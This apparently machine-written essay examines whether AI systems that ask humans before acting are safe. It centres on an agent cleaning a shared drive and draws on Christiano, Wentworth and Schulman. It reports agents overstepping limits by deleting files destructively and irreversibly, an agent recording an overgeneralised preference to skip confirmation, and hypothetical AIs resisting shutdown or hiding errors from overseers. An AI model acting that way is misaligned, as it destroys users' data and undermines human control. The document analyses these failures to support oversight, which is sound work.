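# Interpreting human answers when an AI defers to people at every decision

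## What it means for an AI to ask before it acts

One proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, is to have the AI ask before it acts. Under full deference, the AI consults an overseer before every decision and acts only on the reply. The overseer may be one person or a group. Under selective deference, the AI asks about some decisions and settles the others by its own estimate of what the overseer would say. Each question, together with the description and options that come with it, is called a query.

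Asking first is appealing because nobody has to write out a full description of human values beforehand. But the AI still has to put its options in terms the overseer understands, choose what to ask about, and work out what the reply covers. Simple versions of this are already in everyday use. According to Anthropic's documentation, agents built on its Claude models pause when they need permission to use a tool (to delete files, say) or have a clarifying question, and wait until someone responds.

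Suppose a research group's shared drive holds 40,000 files and is nearly full. The group tells an AI agent to free some space. The agent looks through the drive and asks the group's data manager, "May I delete the duplicates?" The manager says yes.

The agent counts a file as a duplicate if its bytes are identical to another file's, while the manager uses the word for a copy nobody needs. These definitions overlap a great deal, so the difference is easy to miss. But a calibration file may sit in two folders because two analysis programs each read it from their own folder. The agent would call one copy a duplicate, though the manager would not, because both are needed. If someone exported a figure once as an image and once as a PDF, the agent would not count either file as a duplicate, because their bytes differ, even though the manager would consider one of them unnecessary.

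### One cycle on the shared drive

The agent begins by predicting what each of its options would do, and a mistake in that prediction affects every later step. SC Media UK's September 2026 report *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that mistook junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere, for ordinary folders while rebuilding a testing environment. It followed the junctions into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. On the shared drive, the same mistake would make a single file reachable by two paths look like two identical files. The agent would ask about deleting the duplicate, the manager would say yes, and the agent would delete the only copy.

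Next the agent chooses which options to show the overseer. It could also compress old raw data, move finished projects to cheaper storage or recommend a bigger disk. In the system Anthropic documents, Claude writes the questions and the options. It can ask at most four questions at a time, with two to four options each. Application developers cannot add their own questions, but they can let users type their own answers. Still, a manager who hears only about duplicates has no particular reason to mention that the old microscope videos could be deleted.

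Then the agent has to describe the option in words. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that grade the work of other AI agents, includes a task to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new directory. In one run, the agent moved only one file from each of seven identical pairs. The official check required both files in each pair to be moved. The AI judge considered both interpretations and called the agent's choice "defensible". The interpretations differ only in whether the original counts as one of the duplicates. If the manager agrees to delete duplicates from the shared drive and the agent uses the stricter interpretation, it will delete every file that had an exact copy, including the originals.

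Other words cause similar trouble. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, identifies requests such as "ensure no duplicates across both locations". These don't specify a master copy, so agents erase items that exist in only one location. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026), an audit of the agent OpenClaw, warns that an agent told to delete "large" files may take "large" to mean "safe to delete". In each case the person uses a word for a measurable property to mean something a program can't measure.

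An overseer's reply is less reliable when the overseer hasn't taken in what the agent is asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and filesystems, lists user reports about Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In one, the agent repeatedly used a forced-delete command on configuration files, and the user approved each time without reading the prompt. Other reports describe a notification that left out the command awaiting approval, a dialog that scrolled past the agent's reasoning, and a keyboard shortcut that approved an action and also sent a half-typed message as a new instruction.

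When a person answers an agent's question, the agent must interpret the answer. A yes or no distinguishes two cases, but a separate keep-or-delete choice for each of 40,000 files has 2^40,000 possible outcomes, so nearly all the detail in what happens next comes from how the agent interprets the answer and which files that interpretation covers. The interpretation can also extend to later decisions. In a case from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a to-do file, the agent asks for confirmation, and the user answers "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent deletes the file and saves a note that the user "prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts", although the user was talking about only that file.

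Finally the agent acts, and it can make a mistake even if it interpreted the answer correctly. In one of the Claude Code reports, an agent was cleaning up a project when the system expanded a tilde in its delete command into the path of the user's home directory, and the agent erased the whole directory. Delay can also cause errors on a shared drive. If the agent compares files on Monday, a colleague edits one copy on Tuesday and the manager says yes on Wednesday, the agent has permission to delete duplicates, but its list includes a file that is no longer a duplicate.

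### What "still needed" refers to

Several of these failures come from a mismatch between the agent's world model of the drive and the manager's. A world model is an agent's internal account of what exists and how it behaves, which the agent uses to predict results. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a world model needs to capture only the details that are useful for its purpose. The agent's model of the drive contains paths, sizes, dates and byte comparisons, while the manager's contains projects, people and promises to funders.

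Capable agents probably have world models, even if nobody built one in. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to handle a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that involve chance and that the agent can only partly observe. But a model that predicts well may still lack the variables that matter to a person.

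A latent variable is something a world model infers rather than observes directly, such as whether a person is happy. On the shared drive, the latent variable that matters is whether a file is still needed. The file system doesn't record this, but the agent can estimate it from the date someone last opened the file. The manager can estimate it better because they know the people, but they are also inferring. They can't be sure, for example, whether the doctoral student who left in the spring will come back for that folder.

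More searching does not always help the agent. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove a bound on what any agent can achieve before its first question. Their own examples are flight reservations and folders, but the argument carries over. Take two possible worlds, one in which a colleague still needs the second copy of a file and one in which nobody does. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the agent's chances of deleting that copy without asking in each world. Let $d$ measure how different the two worlds look to the agent, from 0 (nothing it may read gives any hint) to 1 (what it reads always gives the answer away). Then

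$$|p_1 - p_2| \le d.$$

If $d$ is 0.1, an agent that deletes 95% of unneeded copies without asking must also delete at least 85% of needed ones. The agent cannot lower that minimum by reasoning better, but it can by asking the overseer, who may have evidence that is not on the disk.

An AI that asks whether a file is "still needed" has to work out what those words refer to. This is an example of the pointers problem, which is how to identify what in the world, or in the AI's world model, corresponds to the latent variables that people care about. The name predates John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem*, which argues that asking people to rank options does not solve the problem. "Still needed" might mean that someone will open the file again, but a funder may also require the group to keep raw data for ten years that nobody will ever open. For some files there may be no answer yet,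 because it depends on a project the group has not decided to start. An agent that settles on "someone will open this within a year" is using a variable in its own model that is close to the one the manager cares about. It will be right about most of the drive, but it will miss the files kept only for the funder.

### Describing how to find out

Designers have an AI ask so that they don't have to settle all this in advance. A direct specification for the shared drive would be a rule in the designers' own terms, such as "delete any file that matches another byte for byte and that nobody has opened for two years". Under indirect specification, the designers instead describe how to find out what people want, such as "delete what the data manager agrees to".

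Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, connects the idea to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means describing how to tell what is good instead of describing what is good. Christiano proposes an agent that takes the action it expects its overseer would rate highest after long consideration, so it need not literally ask. Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering* states the whole specification as one question, roughly "Which decision would the user think best after considering the situation at length?"

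Designers who specify an AI's behavior indirectly, by having it ask people, still have to decide whom it asks, what vocabulary it uses, how long the overseer gets to think, and what counts as an answer. For example, if they have the AI ask the data manager but not the students who made the files, they have already taken a position on whose needs count.

### How much goes into one decision

Full deference also requires a definition of a decision. The agent on the shared drive issues keystrokes that make up commands, the commands carry out a plan, and the plan serves the project of freeing space. The agent could ask at any of these levels except the lowest. Christiano explains why in his essay on Arbital. A program moves data from one register to another because that is the next instruction. Working out whether the overseer would approve takes many such moves, so a program that had to check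 each one would never get started. "Every decision" therefore has to mean every decision above some level that the designers choose.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations whose designers chose when its agents must ask first. The agents can ask before writing a file, running a command or submitting a whole workflow. In the "assist" setting, the agent only proposes changes and the user applies them. In "autopilot", it asks about nothing. In the default setting, "approve", the agent works freely inside the user's own project directories but must ask before changing anything outside them and before submitting any workflow. It must also ask before making even a one-line change to its own configuration, because such a change could alter its permissions.

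The manager can answer a coarse query such as "May I free up some space?" in a second, but it leaves almost everything to interpretation. Asking about each file separately avoids the word "duplicates", but at ten seconds an answer, 40,000 files take about 111 hours. The manager can also miss problems that a larger query would reveal. Suppose the agent works from a list it made at the start. It asks about file A, noting that a copy exists at B, and later about file B, noting that a copy exists at A. The manager can reasonably approve both deletions, which together destroy the data.

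### Permission and missing facts

An agent may ask a person for permission ("May I permanently delete this file?") or for a fact ("Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?"). *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses both examples and treats them as separate responses in a test of 156 scenarios, on the grounds that they call for different remedies. An agent can know everything relevant and still lack permission. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for tracking what a user has authorised, gives the example of a traveller who has set a limit of $100. If the agent learns that the fare is $120, it is not allowed to buy the ticket.

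The distinction also affects whether the agent should check something itself or ask the user. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent look up a claim when a read-only check can settle it, and ask the user otherwise. A check cannot supply permission that the user has not given. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners cared about permission but also wanted the action to match what they had meant.

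In practice the two kinds of question overlap. In one of Pochampally's experiments, the experimenter sent the same approval whenever an agent stopped to ask something. The agents went ahead after 117 of 120 plain permission questions, 75% of questions that mixed permission with a request for information, and only a third of questions about timing, since a yes does not answer "now or tonight?" People also have trouble telling the two kinds apart. Three annotators agreed only moderately on whether an agent should stop at all (0.543, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on why (0.437).

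An agent that asks its manager "May I delete the duplicates?" also has to know which copies somebody still needs. The question asks only for permission, so it doesn't prompt the manager to mention this, and a yes looks like a complete answer. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists the chance to query the user before and during a task as an advantage of AIs that carry out limited orders, provided the AI recognises when a situation is ambiguous. This agent may well not recognise the ambiguity, because the question is perfectly clear if duplicates are simply files that match byte for byte.

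### Three views of the scheme

There are roughly three views on whether asking at every decision is a sound basis for a safe AI. Some think it is, because the overseer keeps control of each step and designers never have to commit to a finished account of human values. Critics reply that asking only moves the problem of meaning from the designers' specification to the wording of each question, where a word like "duplicate" can be misinterpreted just as it could in a rule. Others would have the AI ask rarely and predict the remaining answers, since nobody can attend to every decision of a fast agent and a capable one can often tell what the overseer would say. They disagree about whether people can understand the questions, what a reply authorises, whether the AI steers the outcome by choosing what to ask, and how many questions a person can answer well.

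## The case for asking at every decision

The most detailed argument for letting an overseer's judgement settle every decision comes from Christiano's work on approval-directed agents. These agents estimate how highly the overseer would rate each action after long thought, then take the action with the highest estimated rating. On Arbital, Christiano suggests that the agent could estimate the score from 0 to 1 that the overseer would give an action if they understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

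Suppose the agent on the shared drive has found two identical copies of a calibration file. It predicts that the data manager would rate deleting one copy 0.6, moving it to cheaper storage 0.7, and checking with the students who use the file 0.9, so it checks with the students. The agent has no rule about calibration files. It consults people when it predicts the manager would rate that highest. A goal-directed agent, by contrast, picks whatever action it predicts will best achieve its goal. If its goal were to free up space, it would have a reason to avoid asking anyone who might say no.

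### Why nobody has to give the ratings

The agent predicts these scores rather than getting them from the overseer, so one person can oversee many agents and still do other work. An approval-directed agent therefore doesn't literally practise full deference, but the overseer's judgement still determines every action.

A hypothetical review can also be far more thorough than a real one. The imagined overseer can spend hours on a choice that a real one would give ten seconds, and can use assistants, fast computers and even hindsight. They can also judge much smaller steps, such as a chess program's decisions about which line of play to explore next, as well as its final move. Christiano thinks that billions of small choices, each considered this carefully, could add up to a system much smarter than the overseer.

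In another essay on Arbital, Christiano describes an extreme version of the idea. An agent faces a series of yes-or-no decisions and settles each one by asking a question-answering program what the user would decide after long deliberation. Christiano proves that another agent can do better, as judged by the user's considered standard, only if it is also better at answering such questions.

Call this agent A and the rival B. Let $U_t$ be the value, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the user would place on the result if B made the first $t$ decisions and A made the rest. Christiano assumes that the user, having deliberated, picks between the two choices at random, and that the gap between their probabilities equals the gap between the values of their results. So $U_t - U_{t-1}$ is how much likelier B is than A to match the user's verdict on decision $t$. Over all $T$ decisions,

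$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(U_t - U_{t-1}\right) = U_T - U_0,$$

which is the value of having B in charge throughout minus the value of having A in charge throughout. If B gets better results, the sum is positive, and B must have been right more often on a random question from the series.

Given the proof, the scheme can fail only through the answering program or the definition of the user's deliberation. Christiano worries more about the deliberation. It might include growing smarter or developing new branches of science, so nobody can ever run it to check whether its verdicts would be sensible or to train the agent on them. A person in such strange conditions might also become convinced that they were living in a simulation and start answering erratically. The approval-directed version reduces this problem because the imagined deliberation lasts only a few hours, preferably "sitting at my desk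 under completely normal conditions".

### Judging one action instead of a whole future

Christiano argues that scoring a single action takes much less than judging everything that follows from it. A few hours would be far too little time to score a future that runs for billions of years, because the overseer would need to learn more than humanity yet knows and settle what kind of society people should want. He illustrates the difference with two boxes.

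An AI must choose between box A and box B, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who studied the question for long enough could work out which, but the AI has limited evidence and time, so the best it can do is choose the likelier box. An overseer with the same evidence and at least as much time can see that the diamond is probably in A and rate A higher. That rating leads the AI to the best choice it could have made, so the overseer doesn't need to know more than the AI does.

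If that is right, real people can consider and rate a sample of actual decisions. Engineers can then train a model on those ratings by supervised learning, fitting a program to examples labeled with the right answers. Christiano thinks this step turns the idea from speculation into something people could build.

But "what the AI knows" can be a great deal. The agent on the shared drive has compared 40,000 files byte by byte, and the manager will never read the results. Christiano proposes that other AI systems help the overseer catch up, but he leaves open whether they can pass on everything that matters. The diamond example shows that an overseer doesn't need all the wisdom the future will demand, but it doesn't show that the overseer can keep up with a capable agent.

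### When the design is wrong

The scheme is appealing in large part because it commits people to so little in advance. Engineers who give an AI a goal have to get it right, because a sufficiently capable AI may never correct a mistaken one. Christiano points out that they might also lock in subtler mistakes, such as a bad theory of how to make decisions or bad starting assumptions about what is likely. Approval-direction postpones these choices until a case comes up. Say the research group's funder announces in June that the group must keep raw data for ten years. An agent following a deletion rule from March will keep deleting data, but an approval-directed agent that hears the news will expect the manager to rate those deletions badly and will stop.

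If the overseer would approve, the agent can also change how it reasons, how it makes decisions, and even who oversees it. This helps correct flaws, but it can also make a mistake permanent. A manipulator might persuade the overseer to hand over the role, and from then on the agent would act on the manipulator's judgement.

Christiano also expects errors to do less damage when an agent acts on predicted ratings than when it pursues a goal. If an apathetic overseer evaluates every action superficially, an agent that predicts those ratings will do careless work, and people will soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is more dangerous because it has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might fix it. Christiano allows one exception, an overseer who deliberately approves of actions that conceal the problem.

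Arbital's *Act based agents* extends this argument to a wider family of designs that serve what the user wants in the short term. An AI needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. Christiano pictures the correct interpretation of human preferences at the centre of a huge crater of interpretations that are good enough. An AI that starts anywhere in the crater will, for example, ask the user what to do and refrain from manipulation, and these habits will bring it closer to the centre.

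The argument is strongest for disasters that nearly every interpretation of the overseer's wishes rules out, and weaker for the calibration file. An agent can be well inside the crater, mean no harm, ask about "duplicates" and still delete a copy that an analysis program needs. Further questions will improve its understanding but won't restore the file. An irreversible loss of data can still count as "mild" here, because the word means mild compared with an AI working against its users.

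A harder test comes when the overseer firmly tells an AI to turn itself off, but the AI calculates that it would serve people better by staying on. A goal-directed AI then has a reason to stay on, while an approval-directed AI shuts down because it expects a high rating for doing so. If the overseer made exceptions for emergencies in which the AI has good information, the approval-directed AI would follow those too. Christiano concedes that this approach gets the right behaviour without explaining how an AI should reason about its own possible errors, a question the approach leaves to the overseer.

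### The cost of relying on the overseer

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if the action looks good to the agent and would look good to the overseer. Christiano accepts that the weaker of the two therefore limits the quality of its decisions. For example, an approval-directed chess program won't play a winning sacrifice if its overseer would miss the point even after hours of study, although an ideal chess program would play it. Likewise, if the agent turns out to be smarter than its designers expected, some of its intelligence goes to waste. Christiano calls this a serious problem but says people can fix it by trial and error.

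His remedy is to improve the overseer and the agent together. People start with simple agents that they can easily judge. Those agents then advise the overseer, or help oversee a more powerful successor, and the process repeats. This works only if the overseers at each stage want to become more capable and can recognise a real improvement.

On Arbital, Christiano says that users must be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. He thinks this is less demanding than it sounds. A person may take a few days, and use other AI systems, to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. People can also delegate the job to others they trust, as they already do with engineers at Google. He proposes this arrangement only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it was when he wrote.

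A person can spend a few days on each decision when the decisions are hypothetical, or when they check only a sample. That would be far too slow if an AI actually asked about every decision. Arguments for judging every action therefore don't necessarily justify asking about every action, and most of Christiano's arguments support only judging.

### Designing the ratings

Even an overseer with excellent judgement can give ratings that lead the agent to make bad decisions. Christiano's example is an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge. The agent thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes the overseer knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose the overseer rates whichever action is actually best 1 and every other action 0. The agent then sees a 99% chance that crossing will be rated 1, so it drives across.

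Christiano proposes two corrections. The overseer can give the top rating to the action that was best given the agent's information, so that crossing scores well only if the agent knew the bridge was safe. Or the overseer can make the ratings reflect how good or bad each result would be, with a terrible rating for a collapse and a small penalty for needless caution. The table shows the rules applied to illustrative numbers, assuming that a 1% risk of collapse is not worth taking.

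| How the overseer rates | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for staying off | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is in fact best, 0 otherwise | 0.99 | 0.01 | Crosses |
| 1 for the best action given what the agent knew, 0 otherwise | 0 | 1 | Stays off |
| 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for staying off, 0 for a collapse | 0.99 | 0.995 | Stays off |

With ratings based on results, the agent stays off only if the overseer rates staying off above 0.99, which means treating a wasted trip as less than a hundredth as bad as a collapse. If the overseer rates staying off at 0.98 because delays annoy them, the agent drives.

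Christiano thinks the overseer should probably use both corrections, judging an action on the information the agent had and also rating it by its results. The overseer would then need to know what that information was and to put numbers on how much worse one result is than another. Those numbers are a small part of the specification of values that designers hoped to avoid writing.

The same thing can happen less dramatically on the shared drive. Suppose that for each of 10,000 copies, the agent is 99% sure nobody needs it. If the manager's ratings simply mark each choice right or wrong, the agent will delete all 10,000, including about 100 that someone needed.

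The overseer in the bridge example knows whether the bridge will hold. Predicting the overseer's rating does not give the agent that knowledge, but if the agent asked, it would find out and would not need a clever rating rule. Christiano recommends that in high-stakes situations the overseer should sometimes make the agent actually consult them, even when it has correctly predicted the answer. An agent with that habit will also sometimes ask when it is confident but wrong.

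### Decisions about asking

To ask the overseer a question, the agent has to decide what to ask about, when to ask and how to word the question. If it must consult the overseer about each of those decisions too, every question requires more questions first, and the agent never gets to act.

In his reply on Arbital, Christiano builds on the point that no program can stop to check its lowest-level instructions. A goal-directed program doesn't reason about its goal at every step either, and often follows heuristics (rules of thumb) that someone chose because they tended to help. An approval-directed agent can also follow heuristics, provided that people chose or trained them because they lead to actions the overseer approves of.

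He gives an example from his own programming. He had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation, using a simple heuristic that worked only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice. That model could then decide whether to use A, use B or ask him for more examples, and it would not need a further query to make that decision.

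This answers the charge that the scheme is incoherent. It also means that when the agent decides what to ask about, nobody approves how it decides. On the shared drive, some heuristic led the agent to ask about duplicates and say nothing about the old microscope videos, and the manager's yes did not cover that choice. Even a fully deferential agent always relies on such heuristics, so designers have to get them right by other means.

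A related worry is that the agent might pursue goals internally to predict ratings well, such as by running whatever calculation makes its predictions more accurate. If it searches hard enough for highly rated actions, it may also find some that the overseer would rate highly by mistake. Christiano suggests applying approval to the agent's internal steps as well. The agent would then run a calculation because the overseer would approve of running it, and the overseer would not approve of a search for their own mistakes.

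Critics object that this only moves the mistakes down a level, since the overseer can misjudge internal steps too. One response is to keep the overseer more capable than whatever process proposes the steps, which again requires the overseer and agent to improve together. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone can build a capable approval-directed agent without internal goals.

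He originally doubted that engineers could find such an agent by searching through possible systems and testing them from the outside. A system that earns high approval in tests may not seek approval elsewhere. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproducing, but they don't reliably try to reproduce. He later came to think such a search could probably work. His change of mind matters because developers make today's leading models largely by automated training, with limited insight into what it produces.

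### Approval from someone who understands

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes something closer to having AIs literally ask people. He starts from a future in which AIs largely do what people intend and outperform them at almost every job. Companies run by AIs would decide faster than companies run by people, so there would be strong economic pressure to give AIs increasing control, and perhaps similar pressure on armies and governments. People could therefore end up with little say even if the AIs behaved well.

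Schulman would therefore build AIs that ask a human for approval before any consequential action, such as a transaction above a certain value or a decision that seriously affects someone, like firing them. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK". The AI might first need to teach them the background, and might even quiz them to check that they understood.

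A real overseer may approve without reading, as the Claude Code user did with the forced deletions. Christiano's version avoids this problem by imagining an ideal overseer, while the quiz addresses it. If the data manager had to say what would happen to the two analysis programs before approving a deletion, the conflict over the word "duplicate" would probably become apparent. But the AI would write both the lesson and the quiz, so if it has overlooked the analysis programs, the manager can answer every question correctly and still miss the problem.

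Schulman points out that people can start using the idea now. An assistant that asks before spending someone's money or giving their password to another site offers some protection against phishing. He thinks the requirement is challenging but achievable with existing alignment techniques.

He also acknowledges its flaws. Asking slows everything down, so companies will feel pressure to drop the requirement. He considers regulation the most serious problem, because once regulators get involved, workers in each occupation may lobby them to stop AIs from doing work that AIs could do well. A requirement meant as a safeguard could then prevent many of the benefits of AI. He compares this to the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

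Schulman calls the requirement a leash, but he intends the model to enforce it on itself. This creates another difficulty, because the model must recognise when an action is consequential. An agent that regards byte-identical files as interchangeable will regard deleting one as trivial, and it won't ask. The model is then least likely to consult anyone when it has misunderstood what matters.

### The power to stop and the duty to ask

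Microsoft's recent policy documents put more weight on a person's power to stop an AI. In September 2026 the company published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code's overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI, and it forbids models to try to evade human oversight (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Models also must not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). When Microsoft released the draft, it was not yet training models on these principles. It planned to revise them after a public consultation and use the new version to guide development from 2027.

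A model can obey all of these prohibitions without asking permission. They protect a person's ability to watch and intervene, but the person still has to notice that something is wrong, which is hard when the model acts quickly. The coding agent that followed junctions out of its testing environment deleted more than 400 files a second. Someone who took thirty seconds to stop it would have lost at least 12,000 files. Asking before the first deletion could have saved all of them, if the question had shown where the junctions led.

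Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should treat an AI model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or be compromised. He says an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, and every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. He does not ask for human approval before each action.

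Nadella does insist that the controls on what a model may access and do must sit outside the model. He traces this to a 1970s information security principle that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanism that enforces its permissions. Schulman's leash doesn't meet that standard, because the model enforces it on itself. Nadella thinks that using a second model to watch the first doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the result may be one opaque system watching another.

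An external permission check can combine the two approaches. In PegasusAI Studio, for example, the designers, not the agent, decide which kinds of action need approval, so the agent can't skip asking because it judges an action unimportant. But such a check responds to things a program can detect, such as a delete command or a folder's location. It can guarantee that someone approves deleting the calibration file, but it can't warn them that an analysis program still uses the file.

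Some rules instead require oversight based on how a decision could affect people. Microsoft's *AI code of conduct*, which binds customers who build on the company's AI services, prohibits applications from making decisions "without appropriate human oversight" if those decisions may have a consequential impact on someone's legal or financial position. This is close to Schulman's test, and it covers harms that no list of commands would capture. But someone has to judge which impacts are consequential and how much oversight is appropriate, and a customer could reasonably read the rule as requiring approval of each decision or only a periodic review.

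## The case that asking only moves the problem of meaning

When the data manager tells the agent that nobody needs the second copy of the calibration file, the manager is reporting a belief, perhaps a good one. But the manager wants the copy to actually be unneeded, and an agent that acts on the reply has only the belief as a guide. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth uses this gap between belief and fact to argue against relying on people's answers.

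### What people value and what they can report

Much of what people want concerns things they could never check. They care whether strangers they will never meet are happy. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living well, but never find out. In a later note on the essay, Wentworth imagines people paying to have names etched on a plaque and sent out of the solar system. They would mind if someone removed the plaque just before launch, even though they would never learn of it.

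Yet people also understand the things they value through concepts from their own world models. They want happy people and healthy trees, not particular arrangements of molecules, and they wanted these things long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Some of these concepts may not refer to anything real. A person who wants ghosts to be happy wants this to be true, not just to believe it, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do about that wish. Wentworth's puzzle is how people can care about the actual state of the world when the concepts they use to describe what they want may not match anything in it.

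*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a formal version of this picture. Let $\xi$ be a complete course of events and let $\omega$ range over the features a person cares about. The value of $\xi$ to that person is

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R(\omega),$$

where $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how strongly feature $\omega$ is present and $R(\omega)$ is how much the person likes it. The feature strengths are idealised, and the person may be unable to compute them. The data manager could know every $R$ perfectly (free space is nice, losing needed data is terrible) and still approve a bad plan, because they can't work out how many needed files it would lose. A verdict on a plan mixes what the manager wants with what the manager guesses, and the agent hears only the mixture.

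### Ranking pictures of possible worlds

Wentworth's main example is an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking for a ranking. Two of the worlds differ in whether a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. Nobody can inspect a whole world, and the AI doesn't yet know that this difference matters, so it has no reason to point it out. The person therefore ranks the two worlds about equally. If the pictures do include a news photograph of mass graves, the person ranks that world low, and the AI may conclude that people want genocides to go unreported.

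The AI treats the person's estimate of how good a world is as the world's actual goodness, and then favours worlds that bias the estimate upwards. This happens even though nobody lies or answers carelessly.

Something similar could happen on the shared drive. Suppose the agent runs trial cleanups on a backup and shows the manager screenshots of the results. The manager likes tidy folders and ranks any screenshot with a "file not found" warning lower. The agent could learn from these rankings to stop deleting files that programs need, or it could equally well learn to turn off the warnings.

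Wentworth points out that calling the person's estimate wrong, as this diagnosis does, assumes that there is a true value. Hardly anyone would doubt that assumption for a genocide, but it is shakier for a file whose usefulness depends on a project the group hasn't decided to start.

### Ranking actions instead

An obvious repair is to drop the pictures and have the AI say what it could do, so that the person ranks the actions directly. Full deference works this way, so Wentworth's answer applies to it with full force. A person who ranks actions well is ranking them by

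$$\mathbb{E}[\,u(X) \mid do(a)\,].$$

Here $X$ stands for all the variables in the person's world model, including the latent ones, and $u(X)$ is how good things are for that person for given values of those variables. The AI's action is $a$, and $do(a)$ means that the AI brings the action about, rather than that someone learns it happened. If the manager learned that a colleague had deleted a file, they would take it as a sign that nobody needed the file, but a deletion by the agent is no such sign. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything that might follow, weighted by probability. The probabilities have to come from the person's own model because $u$ is defined only over the variables in that model.

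Suppose the manager values the freed space at 1 and the loss of a needed file at −30, and thinks there is a 2% chance that anything still uses the second calibration copy. The expected utility of deleting it is $1 - 0.02 \times 30 = 0.4$, so the manager says yes. The agent may have read the settings of both analysis programs and put the chance at 95%, which makes the expected utility −27.5. The manager's yes correctly reports the result of the first calculation, which differs from the second only in the probability it uses.

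Wentworth allows that people can compare actions without evaluating the whole world. If someone's utility is a sum of separate terms and an action changes only one, they need to evaluate only that one. This is why the manager can approve deleting an old log without a theory of good research. But the shortcut depends on knowing which terms the action changes. When asked about "duplicates", the manager thinks about space and clutter and doesn't consider the term for the second analysis program.

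Wentworth says the ranking is reliable only if people have enough processing power to predict what the AI's actions will do, and a world model that can represent those actions and is accurate enough to predict their effects correctly.

With the shared drive, the first requirement quickly becomes hard to meet. To judge a large cleanup, the manager would have to trace each file to the programs and people that use it. The manager would also have to consider deletions together, because deleting two files can be disastrous even if deleting either one alone would be harmless. The 40,000 files form almost 800 million pairs. Christiano imagines an overseer with hours to think and assistants to help, which is a reasonable response to this part of the problem.

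Thinking for hours helps much less when the overseer's model is inaccurate. Suppose a student gave one of the analysis programs its own folder in May and told nobody. The manager would still approve the deletion after a week of reflection. Wentworth also finds it hard to say what accuracy means here. People usually judge a model by how well it predicts what they will observe, but an overseer's model has to get the latent variables right. Two models of the drive might predict the same access dates but differ on which files are still needed.

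The last requirement fails when the AI does something that the person's model cannot represent. Wentworth's example is a premodern thinker confronted with genetic engineering. On the drive, the agent might propose replacing the two identical calibration files with hard links, so that the same data appears under two names. Each program would still find a file where it expects one, but if someone edits the file in place through one name, the change appears under the other name too. The manager might reasonably ask whether there will still be two copies, but neither yes nor no would be correct in the manager's sense of "copy".

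If the AI uses the manager's model, it inherits the manager's mistake about the folders, but if it uses its own, "still needed" may not correspond to anything in that model. Wentworth exempts only AI that purely imitates people, which he thinks has a mostly separate set of problems.

### What more answers can settle

It is tempting to think that enough answers would eventually reveal what the manager cares about. There is a simple reason why some kinds of answer never will. Let $O$ be everything the manager observes, and define

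$$u'(O, a) = \mathbb{E}[\,u(X) \mid O, do(a)\,].$$

A second manager might care only about $u'$, how good things look to the manager. The two managers would answer every "Should I do this?" question identically because they go by the same number, but they would want different things from an AI. If the agent reads a settings file that the manager has never seen and finds that a program needs the copy, the first manager wants it to hold off, while the second doesn't care.

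A hypothetical question does distinguish the two managers. Asked "If a program reads this copy, should I keep it?", the first would say yes and the second wouldn't care. Asking can therefore do more than Wentworth's examples might suggest. But to ask this question, the agent must already have thought of the programs, and it was asking the manager because it didn't know what mattered.

Abram Demski arrives at hypothetical questions differently in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). Demski imagines teaching an AI what "building a bridge" means. The AI first learns a general model of the physical world, then learns from labelled examples which states count as bridge-building. Because people supplied the labels, there is always a rival hypothesis that "building a bridge" means being one of the situations that people labelled that way for this system. This hypothesis fits the examples at least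 as well as the intended meaning does. More examples can't rule it out, because nobody can label the same example both positive and negative.

The rival hypothesis, "the manager labelled this file as needed", may fit the labels on the drive better. If the manager labels 500 files and gets 10 wrong, the rival matches all 500 labels, while "someone needs this file" matches 490.

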